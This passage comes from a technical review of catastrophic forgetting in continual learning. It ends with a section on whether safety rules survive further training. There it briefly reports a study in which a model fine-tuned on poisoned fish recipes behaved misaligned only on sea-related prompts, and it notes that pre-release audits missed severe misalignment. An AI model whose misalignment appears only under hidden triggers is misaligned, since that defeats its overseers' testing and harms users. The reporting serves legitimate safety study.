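When the tasks share a solution and the model starts at a distance of 1 from it, the second factor is sin²θ, so the product matches the angle formula. For such tasks, the residual shrinks as the overlap grows, because learning the first task already teaches the model most of the second. The conclusion that aligned tasks are riskier treats the residual as fixed. If the tasks conflict, the residual may not shrink, and similar inputs do increase the risk of forgetting. For A and C, both factors are 1, and the model forgets A completely.

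### Random changes to the inputs

A popular benchmark creates new tasks by shuffling the pixels of the same images. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear version of it. The second task has the same targets as the first, but its inputs are randomly rotated within a random subspace. The subspace covers a fraction α of the input dimensions, so α = 0 leaves the task unchanged and α = 1 transforms it completely.

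They derived the expected forgetting after one pass for the worst possible first task. This forgetting depends on α and on the ratio of independent inputs in the first task to weights. The table gives values of their formula for large models, on a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| Independent inputs per weight | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
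| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only in the last row, where the model has 100 times as many weights as it needs for the task. The peak occurs because forgetting depends on the product of overlap and residual. For a task with a single input, the overlap between the new input and the old one is about 1 − α, and the residual is α because the model's output on the new input is too small by that fraction. The squared error on the old task is therefore α²(1 − α)², which is largest at α = 0.5, where it equals 0.0625. With more weights, completely different tasks cause almost no forgetting, but half-transformed tasks still cause at least this much.

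In the first row, the second task determines every weight, so the new weights are the old ones rotated, and forgetting is 2α. Tasks that determine every weight generally have no common solution, so any learner that solves the second must get worse at the first. This conflict only partly explains why forgetting rises steadily as tasks become less similar. In the second row, the tasks share a solution with high probability, and forgetting under gradient descent still rises.

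Goldfarb and colleagues reconcile this with the result that tasks at 90 degrees are safe by pointing out that two random directions are close to 90 degrees apart only if the space has many dimensions. In p dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√p. The angle is therefore about 89.4 degrees with 10,000 weights, but about 45 degrees with only two, which is the worst angle for a single pass.

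Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. Goldfarb and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a central square of each 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit or letter. A network with layers of 400 units forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, or about a third to three quarters of the image's area. In networks with layers of 20 or 40 units, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling the whole image was about as harmful as shuffling part of it.

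### Reusing a unit or recruiting another

In all the linear results, the features are fixed. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studied networks that learn their features. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" network trains on those labels. Each task has its own teacher, so the experimenter can set the similarity between tasks exactly.

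In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit, and the student has two, enough to solve both tasks perfectly. The tasks share the student's hidden units but have separate output weights, so the student needs a task label. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights. Both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution, so they differ only in how the teachers map inputs to outputs.

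Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error during training, assuming very many input dimensions. The equations closely matched simulations in 10,000 dimensions. The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar. When the teachers were unrelated, forgetting began only after a delay and remained small. When they had identical input weights, the error on the first task rose quickly but then fell back to a low level.

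Similarity also affected learning of the second task. At first, students learned it faster if its teacher resembled the first one. All of them then stopped improving for a while, and only those whose two teachers were nearly unrelated went on to learn the task fully. A student starting from random weights would have learned any of these tasks, so training on a similar task first had kept the other students from fully learning the second.

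A follow-up paper, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022), proposed an explanation for why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that people who own only a hammer treat everything as a nail. After the first task, one of the student's hidden units produces nearly all of the output and the other is almost unused. To avoid forgetting, the student should leave the active unit unchanged and use the other for the second task. Gradient descent comes close to doing this when the tasks are unrelated. When they are nearly the same, it reuses the active unit, which does little damage because that unit hardly has to change. For tasks in between, it moves the active unit partway towards the new task and uses the other unit to make up the difference, which causes the most interference.

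They tested this on a two-layer network that classified pictures of clothing. The second task blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a new one, in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends. To see which units each task used, they switched the units off one at a time and measured how much the error rose. The network relied mostly on one or two units for the first task, and these tended to matter more for the second task when the two tasks were more similar.

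The best remedy also depended on similarity. In the teacher-student setting, replay worked far better than elastic weight consolidation when tasks were either nearly identical or unrelated. At intermediate similarity, a strong penalty on weight changes preserved the first task better than replay did, even at the highest replay rate. Resetting all the student's weights before training it on the two tasks together also improved its performance on both at intermediate similarity. Access to old data is therefore not always enough, because the weights learned on the first task can be a bad starting point for learning both. Lee and colleagues call this "catastrophic slowing".

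### Similar inputs that need different answers

Two tasks can need the same features but different readouts, the output weights that turn features into answers. In an example from the 2021 paper, one task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and another is to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones. Both depend on recognising the digits. Other tasks, such as counting blue squares and counting red circles, need different features but could use the same readout.

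*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) derives simple formulas that separate the two kinds of similarity. In each task, a few hidden variables s determine both the input, x = As, and the desired output, y = Bs. Each task has its own A and B. The feature similarity a is the correlation between the two tasks' versions of A, and the readout similarity b is the correlation between their versions of B. A linear model with a single set of weights learns one task and then the other.

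If the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden variables, and an untrained model has an error of 1, the average errors are

- on task 2, after learning only task 1: 1 − 2ab + a²
- on task 1, after then learning task 2: a² × (1 − 2ab + a²).

The second error is again the square of the overlap multiplied by the error on the new task before training on it.

| Feature similarity a | Readout similarity b | Error on task 2 before training on it | Error on task 1 afterwards |
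|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows swap the same two similarity values. New inputs with familiar answers cause little forgetting, but familiar inputs with new answers leave the model worse than an untrained one on both measures, even though both similarities are positive. When a = 1 and b = 0, the tasks contradict each other, so no learner can solve both. At any lower feature similarity in this model, the tasks have a common solution, and the forgetting comes from how gradient descent learns.

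One remedy is to switch off a random selection of inputs in each task. If a third of the inputs stay on, the effective feature similarity falls to a third of its value. For the second row of the table, this lowers the error on task 1 from 1.03 to 0.08 and the initial error on task 2 from 1.27 to 0.91. For the first row, however, it raises the initial error on task 2 from 0.55 to 0.83, because the model loses useful knowledge from task 1. The best setting depends on how the tasks are related, which may be unknown.

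Hiratani also found that a penalty using the full matrix of relations between inputs gives perfect retention at any similarity. The usual approximation, which uses one number per weight, is much less reliable. The paper measures transfer before training on the second task, so this result does not show that the model can learn that task. If a = 1 and b = 0, a model that keeps the first task cannot learn the second.

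In simulations by Lee and colleagues in 2021, by contrast, student networks forgot most when feature and readout similarity were about equal, for a fixed sum of the two. These networks had separate output weights for each task, so they could use the same features and still give different answers. Hiratani's model uses the same weights for both tasks, which makes a difference in readouts much more harmful.

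Results can also depend on when the experimenter measures forgetting. In the same simulations, peak error on the first task after the switch was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts. At the end of training, error on the first task was lowest when both the features and the readouts were identical. Learning the same task again could temporarily increase the student's error.

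### When only some of the shared inputs matter

Overlap between inputs can also mislead because some inputs have little to do with what the model has to learn. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate this irrelevant overlap from the overlap that causes forgetting. Their theory covers very wide networks that change their weights as little as possible when they learn a new task. In a simplified version of it, where the hidden layers stay fixed, forgetting after a second task is

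2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity).

Relevant-feature similarity measures the extent to which the features that determine the answers lie in directions common to both tasks. Rule similarity measures how similarly the tasks use those directions. As before, a model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. The formula treats the two tasks as interchangeable, which is reasonable when the same random procedure generates both.

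Both very similar and very different tasks can cause little forgetting. If relevant-feature similarity is 0.5 and rule similarity is 0.45, forgetting is 0.1. With the same feature similarity but unrelated rules, forgetting rises to 1. If the rules are unrelated but relevant-feature similarity is only 0.05, forgetting is again 0.1.

Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks made from photographs. In each task, some images had the label +1 or −1 and the rest, called distractors, had the label 0. They varied each kind of similarity separately by changing the number of shared images, shared non-distractors and reversed labels. The formula accurately predicted forgetting, while the overall overlap between inputs had no effect on forgetting. Two tasks could therefore share many images without interfering much, as long as most of those images were distractors.

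Over longer sequences, forgetting of the first task rose towards a limit, at a speed that depended mainly on relevant-feature similarity. It rose quickly and levelled off when the tasks were similar, but accumulated slowly when they were dissimilar. Forgetting can therefore become substantial even if it is small at first. For example, an error of 0.02 after one further task will eventually rise to about 0.05 if the curve has a time constant of 2 tasks, but to about 0.41 if the time constant is 20 tasks.

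Deeper networks forgot less after one new task in all the benchmarks tested, which used networks with one to nine hidden layers. But in the sequences tracked for longer, forgetting took longer to level off in deeper networks, so depth made less difference to the final amount of forgetting.

### Perfect retention without useful learning

Giving each task its own output weights usually reduces forgetting, but it can hide another failure. Shan and colleagues analysed a network with one shared hidden layer that learns two tasks and changes its hidden weights as little as possible. They combine the overlap between the tasks' inputs and the agreement between their rules into a similarity score γ, which is 1 for identical tasks, about 0 for unrelated tasks and −1 for tasks with the same inputs and opposite rules.

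For a network with 1,000 hidden units and γ = 0.5, the theory gives three ranges:

- With fewer than 1,000 examples per task, the new output weights can fit the second task on their own. The hidden layer does not change, so the network forgets nothing.
- Between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, the hidden layer has to change, but it can do so without affecting the outputs on the first task. The network still forgets nothing and fits its new training examples, but its error on new inputs from the second task grows without limit.
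- Above 4,000 examples, the network learns a rule that works on new inputs from the second task, and partly forgets the first.

The upper boundary is at 1/γ² examples per hidden unit. For γ = 0.84 it is about 1,400 examples, so the middle range is narrow. For negative γ there is no upper boundary, so adding data never moves the network out of the middle range. Simulations with shuffled and split sets of handwritten digits showed the predicted changes.

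### Similarity inside the network

The theories in which forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity followed puzzling experimental results. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on pairs of animals, such as cats and horses, or pairs of objects, such as ships and trucks. A network that had learned one pair forgot less if the next pair was of the same kind. But when a network first learned two animals and two objects together, and then a new pair of objects, it forgot the old objects more than the animals.

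They attributed the difference to what the network had learned from the first task. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently from objects, so a new pair of animals activates many of the same features. A network that has learned to tell animals and objects apart represents them differently, so training on new objects makes it forget less about animals. In both experiments, the second task that caused the most forgetting was the one whose representation was moderately similar to that of the first.

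To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category, "other", to the first task and filled it with images from classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. They also varied how similar the second task was to the first by blending the original images with new ones, and found the most forgetting at intermediate blends.

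Their mathematical model freezes the features after the first task and trains only the output weights. Each training step then changes an old output by at most the product of the step size, the overlap between old and new features, and the slope of the loss on the new task. This limit is again overlap multiplied by what is left to learn. Freezing the features is only an approximation, but in their networks the layers near the input changed little during the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their earlier values restored much of the accuracy on the first task.

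How similar two tasks look to a person may therefore be a poor guide to how much they interfere. For example, Palit and colleagues found that recall collapsed for biographies that shared no details with the new ones.

### What each study means by similarity

Two tasks can be similar by one definition and dissimilar by another. For example, classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large use the same images, so all the principal angles are zero, but the required answers are largely unrelated. If one output has to serve both tasks, they have no common solution, so the angle formula does not apply.

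| Study | Definition of similarity | When forgetting is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues | Angles between the inputs of tasks that share a solution | At 45° after one pass, and at smaller angles with more passes |
| Doan and colleagues | Angles between features, with the residual treated as fixed | At the smallest angles |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Share of the input space that a random rotation leaves unchanged | At about half if the model has many spare weights, otherwise at zero |
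| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Angle between the teachers' input weights, with the same inputs | At intermediate similarity |
| Lee and colleagues, 2022 | The same angle, or the proportion of old data in a blend | At intermediate similarity |
| Hiratani | Separate correlations for features and readouts | With similar features and different readouts |
| Shan and colleagues, shared output | Overlap in relevant features, and agreement between rules | With the same relevant features and different rules |
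| Shan and colleagues, separate outputs | One score that combines inputs and rules | Only above 1/γ² examples per hidden unit |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Overlap between the network's own representations | At intermediate similarity |

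## What does guaranteed retention cost in the ability to learn?

Several methods forbid or limit changes to the weights that old tasks depend on. Some of these methods are proven to prevent forgetting, but only under certain conditions, and the restrictions leave the learner with fewer ways to fit the next task.

### Moving only in free directions

After each task, orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights for the task's examples. It then removes any component along the stored gradients from every later update. In a linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, so later updates can change the weights only in the free directions, which are orthogonal to the stored inputs.

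In a deep network, the gradients change as the weights move, so the protection is only approximate. Suppose the output on an old example is w1 + w2², and training on the old task ended with w2 = 0. The stored gradient is (1, 0), so the method lets w2 change freely. Moving w2 by 0.1 changes the old output by only 0.01, but moving it by 1 changes the output by 1.

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, worked out when the method guarantees zero forgetting. Training on each task must end near a minimum of that task's loss, and the parameters reached on different tasks must be close together. Each old loss is then approximately quadratic near its minimum. If H is the sum of the old losses' curvature matrices (Hessians), an update D causes no forgetting when DᵀHD = 0, and any update orthogonal to the stored gradients satisfies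 this. The error in the quadratic approximation can grow with the cube of the distance moved.

Like Peng and Vidal's extension to deep networks, gradient projection memory works layer by layer. It keeps changes to each layer's weights orthogonal to the inputs that layer received on old examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that this prevents forgetting in ReLU networks even if the weights move a long way, but they assume that weights in different layers do not interact in the curvature of the loss. Peng and Vidal's argument makes this assumption unnecessary for the stored examples.

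Lanzillotta and colleagues compared orthogonal gradient descent with gradient projection memory on handwritten digits at five rotations. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent ended an average distance of 8.2 from the weights it had found for earlier tasks. Orthogonal gradient descent forgot about as much as plain gradient descent at this rate, while gradient projection memory forgot little. At a rate of 0.00001, the distance was 1.2 and both methods worked. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore needs the weights to stay close to their old values, which limits what the network can learn.

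### When no free directions remain

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, and each unrelated task uses 50 directions that no earlier task used. After t tasks, 1,000 − 50t directions are free, so none are left after 20 tasks. From then on, the weights can't change at all under exact protection. Doubling the number of features would postpone this to 40 tasks. If each task after the first added only 10 new directions, the original model would have room for 96 tasks.

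For a linear model, this exhaustion is not a defect of projection, because the 20 old tasks already determine all 1,000 weights.

Learning slows well before the last free direction is used up. After 19 tasks with randomly chosen directions, only 5% of the space is free, so a typical new input has about 5% of its squared length in the free part. A protected gradient step then corrects the output by only 5% as much as an unprotected step with the same step size. Fitting a single example takes about 20 times as many steps, and the weights must move about 4.5 times as far.

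Störk tested what happens when a learner runs out of free directions, using artificial tasks that each used two. Average error stayed at zero until the number of tasks reached half the number of features, then rose. In another experiment, the features drifted over time. The tasks used only about four directions at any moment, but a learner that kept protecting every version of the features it had seen filled all 60 available directions and could learn nothing more.

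A running estimate that gave recent data more weight kept about 93% of the directions free. Such an estimate avoids running out of free ones by gradually ceasing to protect directions that stop appearing in the data, so it can't guarantee that the model will retain a task it has not seen for a long time.

Projection can also lower accuracy even when many directions are still free. The table gives Störk's results for models with frozen features and a single trainable layer. Accuracy is averaged over all tasks at the end of training, and forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points. The method protects only each task's strongest feature directions, so its guarantee does not cover the others.

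| Tasks | Accuracy, unprotected | Forgetting, unprotected | Accuracy, projection | Forgetting, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in five pairs | 95.9% | 4.0 | 98.0% | 0.3 |
| Digits at five rotations | 71.4% | 16.3 | 68.4% | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 94.5% | 0.9 | 93.3% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 79.5% | 1.4 | 78.1% | 0.0 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 93.9% | 1.0 | 91.6% | −0.4 |
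| CIFAR-100, broad categories | 74.2% | 23.7 | 78.6% | 16.9 |

In four of the six rows, projection forgot less but ended with lower accuracy, because it learned the new tasks less well. The difference in accuracy is clear for ImageNet-R and CUB-200 and within the statistical uncertainty for the other two.

The rotated-digit results suggest why this happens. Different rotations use many of the same features, so later data could improve the weights for all of them, but projection prevents changes to those weights. Störk's own method allows changes in shared directions when two tasks are similar enough, and protects those directions otherwise. It reached 77.1% with almost no forgetting, while replay with ten stored examples per class reached 79.5%. Sharing helps because each task's data give only a rough estimate of the best weights, and exact protection also preserves the errors in that estimate.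 With complete and noiseless data, sharing would not have this advantage.

### Frozen modules

Progressive networks add a new module for each task and freeze the earlier ones. A new module can use the old modules' features but can't change them. If a task label selects the right module at test time, the output for an old task stays the same on every input. This guarantee is stronger than projection's, which covers only stored examples.

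Guaranteeing retention this way makes the model grow with every task. It also rules out backward transfer, because nothing learned later can improve an old module.

Without the label, freezing some weights does not guarantee retention. Suppose the two-weight model solves B with weights (1, 1) and we freeze w1. Training w2 on another task still changes the output on B's input, also (1, 1), because that input uses both weights. To protect B, the model would have to restore the old value of w2 for every input from B, which requires identifying those inputs.

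PackNet applies the same idea to a network of fixed size. After each task, it freezes a small set of weights and prunes the rest, freeing them for later tasks. If every task takes a quarter of the free weights, the network never runs out completely, but only 5.6% of its weights are still free after ten tasks.

A learner can also freeze only the weights that tasks share and retrain a smaller set for each new task. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) compares this with retraining all the weights in a linear model. Partial freezing caused less expected forgetting under a condition that is easier to meet when the tasks' best weights are close together. Partial freezing does not guarantee retention, because later tasks still overwrite the smaller set.

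### Keeping each weight inside an interval

Wołczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, certify a whole region of weight settings instead of a single one. Each weight has an interval, given by a centre and a radius, and together the intervals form a box. After learning a task, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. For each training example, it calculates the lowest and highest score that any setting in the box could give to each class, by passing the intervals through the network layer by layer.
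2. It assumes the worst case, which is the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. If the correct class still wins, every setting in the box classifies that example correctly.
3. It shrinks the intervals until this holds for a chosen share of the examples that the network currently gets right.
4. On later tasks, it keeps every new interval inside the old one.

In one experiment, the network had 95.3% accuracy after learning the first task. With the method set to preserve 95% of that accuracy, the network's accuracy on the task can never fall below about 90.5%, whatever the network learns later. The learner has to store only a centre and a radius for each weight.

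The guarantee covers the training examples, not new inputs from the same task. In practice, the learner estimates the worst-case accuracy from recent batches instead of checking every example. The method excludes batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's values using running averages, because nobody can predict how those averages will change.

A box can leave out settings that solve all the tasks. Suppose the tests for A, B and C each allow a squared error of up to 0.25, so that (0.5, 1.5) passes all three. After learning A and B, the learner might have a box centered at (1, 1) with a radius of 0.25 for each weight. Every setting in this box passes both tests. But w1 can no longer fall below 0.75, so the squared error on C can't fall below about 0.56. A different box would have included (0.5, 1.5), but the learner had to choose its box without information about C.

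Wołczyk and colleagues describe their approach as reducing an NP-hard problem to polynomial time. Keeping one box inside another is easy, but finding a setting in the box that solves the new task still requires ordinary network training, which may fail.

With the ten digits split into five tasks of two digits each, the method reached 98.9% average accuracy when given task labels, against 99.7% for joint training. Without labels, it reached 77.8%, against 99.0%, when it chose between the same two answers for every pair, and 40.7%, against 98.5%, when it chose among all ten digits. The guarantee probably doesn't explain most of this gap, since elastic weight consolidation, which has no guarantee, scored lower in all three settings, at 97.0%, 76.9% and 18.9%.

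The certificate can also guarantee far less accuracy than the network actually achieves. On images of clothing, with a required share of 5%, the guaranteed accuracy on a two-way choice was below 5%, which is worse than guessing, while actual accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. A higher share gave a more useful guarantee but shrank the box faster, and the network then learned later tasks less well. The network could still learn at the end of a 20-task test, but because the intervals can never widen, a long enough sequence of tasks could leave no room for learning.

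### Penalising movement

Regularisation methods discourage forgetting but don't guarantee retention. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, calculated the exact effect of the simplest penalty on two linear regression tasks. The learner first fits task 1, then minimises its average squared error on task 2 plus μ times the squared distance from its task 1 weights. The same weights are best for both tasks, but the targets contain random noise. The analysis also assumes that the same set of perpendicular directions describes how both tasks' inputs vary.

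Along one of these directions, let a be the average squared size of task 1's inputs and b that of task 2's. With n examples per task and a noise variance of 1, the expected errors beyond the noise itself are

- on task 1: (μ² + ab) / (n(b + μ)²)
- on task 2: (μ²b/a + b²) / (n(b + μ)²).

Without a penalty, the error on task 1 is a/(nb), which is large when b is much smaller than a. This is because task 2 then contains little information about this direction, so the learner replaces a good estimate with a noisy one.

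Sometimes a penalty solves this problem while adding little error on task 2. Suppose n = 1,000, a = 1 and b = 0.001. A penalty of μ = 0.01 lowers the error on task 1 from 1 to about 0.009. The same penalty slows learning in directions that are new in task 2. In Li and colleagues' example, the error in such a direction rises from 0.001 to about 0.003.

In another of the paper's examples, no value of μ works. One direction has a = 1 and b = 1/n, so task 1 gives a good estimate that task 2 would spoil. The other has a = 1/n² and b = 1/n, so task 1 gives a very bad estimate that task 2 needs to correct. The table applies the formulas to both directions together for large n.

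| μ | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1/n | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 1/n | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9/n | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Much larger than 1/n | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total error is never below 0.5, however much data the learner has, while training on both datasets together would bring it down to about 2/n. The tasks do not conflict, but the first direction needs a strong penalty and the second a weak one, and the learner can set only one penalty for both. Li and colleagues conjecture that penalties based on the curvature of the old loss would solve such problems. In this example they do. With this better record of the first task, the learner can set a separate penalty of μ = a for each direction, which removes the trade-off and brings both errors down to about 1/n.

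Krishnan and Balaprakash (2021), in *Formalizing the Generalization-Forgetting Trade-Off in Continual Learning*, treat the trade-off as a two-player game. One player alters the data to simulate the largest possible difference between tasks, which raises the loss, and the other adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Krishnan and Balaprakash prove that each task has at least one local balance point, where neither player gains from a small change, and that alternating gradient steps converge to such a point.

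The theorem does not bound forgetting at the balance point. Between A and C, for example, a natural balance is w1 = 0.5, which solves neither task exactly. The balance point also moves with every new task, and Krishnan and Balaprakash acknowledge that they have no result for a whole sequence of tasks. Their proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks to zero and that the gradient never vanishes. The second assumption is awkward because the gradient is zero at a smooth balance point inside the permitted range.

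### Losing plasticity without any protection

A network can lose the ability to learn even when nothing protects its knowledge of old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network had to distinguish two of 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and was tested on 200 others before moving on to another pair. The difficulty stayed the same, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant the network was getting worse at learning.

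With well-chosen settings, networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model or worse. This happened at every learning rate tested, although the decline began at different times.

Forgetting does not explain this result, because the tests covered only the current task. In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned 100 classes of images, adding five at a time while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate.

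In these networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical to others. An inactive ReLU unit outputs zero on every example, so its incoming weights receive no gradient and gradient descent can't reactivate it. In a related experiment with a simulated robot learning to walk, the network's weights also kept growing. Several popular techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse, while a penalty on large weights reduced it.

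Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units during training. The method scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. It gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, then doesn't reset it again until it has had time to learn. In the 100-class experiment, the method reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

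But resetting units can conflict with retention. The score reflects only recent data, and after 500 steps an observation keeps less than 1% of its original weight. A unit that matters only for an old task therefore gets a low score, and resetting it can destroy what the network knew about that task. To avoid this, the learner would need to record which units its old tasks depend on, and each unit it protected would leave one fewer to reset.

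More recently, *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on a much shorter sequence. The researchers split image collections at random into four parts. They trained one network on the first part, then on the first two together, and so on, and another on everything from the start. On CIFAR-100, the incremental network's features gave 74.3% accuracy, against 75.2% for the other network's. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 82.8% and 83.7%, and with a method that learns without labels, they were 73.5% and 76.4%. Hess and colleagues attribute the difference to loss of plasticity, but in the runs with labels, the incremental network also had only a quarter of the training steps to learn from the last part of the data.

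### When perfect retention still falls short

The same study tested whether a learner that forgets nothing would match joint training. Hess and colleagues trained a network on the four parts one after another and saved a full copy after each. They then combined the features of all four copies and trained a linear classifier on top, using all the data. This ensemble keeps every feature the network learned, so they treat it as a learner with perfect retention.

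| Training with labels | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| One part after another | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 70.4% | 80.6% |
| All data so far at each stage | 74.3% | 82.8% |
| All data from the start | 75.2% | 83.7% |

Saving the copies narrowed the gap, but the ensemble still trailed incremental joint training by 3.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on the ImageNet subset. Reducing the ensemble's features to the size of a single network's made almost no difference. The four parts came from the same distribution, so a shift in distribution can't explain the gap either.

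Hess and colleagues call the missing benefit co-observation. A network that sees only part of the data can learn features that work for that part but may never find features that work better for all of it. They illustrated this with two tasks on images of digits. The first was to tell odd from even in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. Joint training did better on this test than the ensemble, even though the ensemble kept everything learned from both tasks.

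The ensemble is an imperfect stand-in for an ideal continual learner because its copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained, which may have made later parts harder to learn. To check this, the researchers built another ensemble from networks trained to preserve their earlier outputs, and it did little or no better. Some of the benefit of co-observation could also be ordinary protection against overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the sequential network went through each set of 12,500 images about 100 times, while the incremental network went through all 50,000 about 25 times in its last stage.

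Replay can recover part of this benefit because it mixes old and new examples during training. On the ImageNet subset, storing 6,250 images from each earlier part matched the ensemble's 80.6% accuracy. Storing 12,500 raised accuracy to 81.3%, closing about a third of the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. A method that preserved the old network's outputs without storing any images reached 79.9%. Preserving old outputs keeps what the network has already learned, but the network may need to see old and new examples together to find features that work better for both.

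## Can a learner be guaranteed to keep values or safety rules?

Developers want some rules to survive all later training, such as never revealing a user's private data. Such a rule is a commitment, which should hold on future inputs as well as on those already tested. A model can pass a task's test with a few wrong answers, but a single wrong answer breaks a commitment, and the input that causes it may be unlike anything in the old data.

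A guarantee about old data fixes the model's outputs only on those data. Suppose the two-weight model must never output more than 1.5 on any input whose components both lie between 0 and 1. After task A its weights are (1, 0), so its output on these inputs is at most 1. It then learns a task with input (1, −1) and target 0, which requires w1 = w2, while a projection method holds its output on A's input at 1. The weights move to (1, 1). The model still solves A, but it outputs 2 on the unseen input (1, 1), which breaks the limit. Weights of (0.7, 0.7) would have solved the new task and stayed within the limit, with a squared error of only 0.09 on A.

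A linear model's largest output on this square of inputs is always at a corner. Three conditions, w1 ≤ 1.5, w2 ≤ 1.5 and w1 + w2 ≤ 1.5, therefore guarantee the commitment on all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. Nobody has such a short list of conditions that would guarantee a language model follows a rule like "never help with fraud".

Not forgetting, in Sanati and colleagues' sense, also doesn't guarantee that a learner will keep a commitment, because an exact Bayesian learner still gives up a rule when the evidence goes against it. If it starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the rule, 20 examples that are each twice as likely if the rule is wrong bring the odds to about even. Only a learner that gives the alternative a probability of exactly zero would keep the rule whatever the evidence.

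### What a test without violations shows

If a model breaks a rule on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So 3,000 tests without a violation give 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%.

At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day could still break the rule 1,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests with no violations. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every violation. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

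The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of those were for fish dishes. They asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no misaligned answers, which puts the rate on those questions below about 0.4%. When they reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, the rate on one of them was 8.7%.

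The bound also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Each further round of training produces a new version, which needs either a new test or a proof that covers the change. For a developer to be 95% confident that the 0.1% bound holds for all of 20 successive versions, each version has to pass about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000. The developer also needs fresh test inputs each time, because a version chosen for doing well on the old ones may do worse on others.

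Testers may also fail to look for the right behaviour. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, but says it is still difficult to find a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers usually fine-tune language models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

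Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tracked scores on six unrelated benchmarks. Those scores hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell a lot when supervised fine-tuning improved it.

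The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

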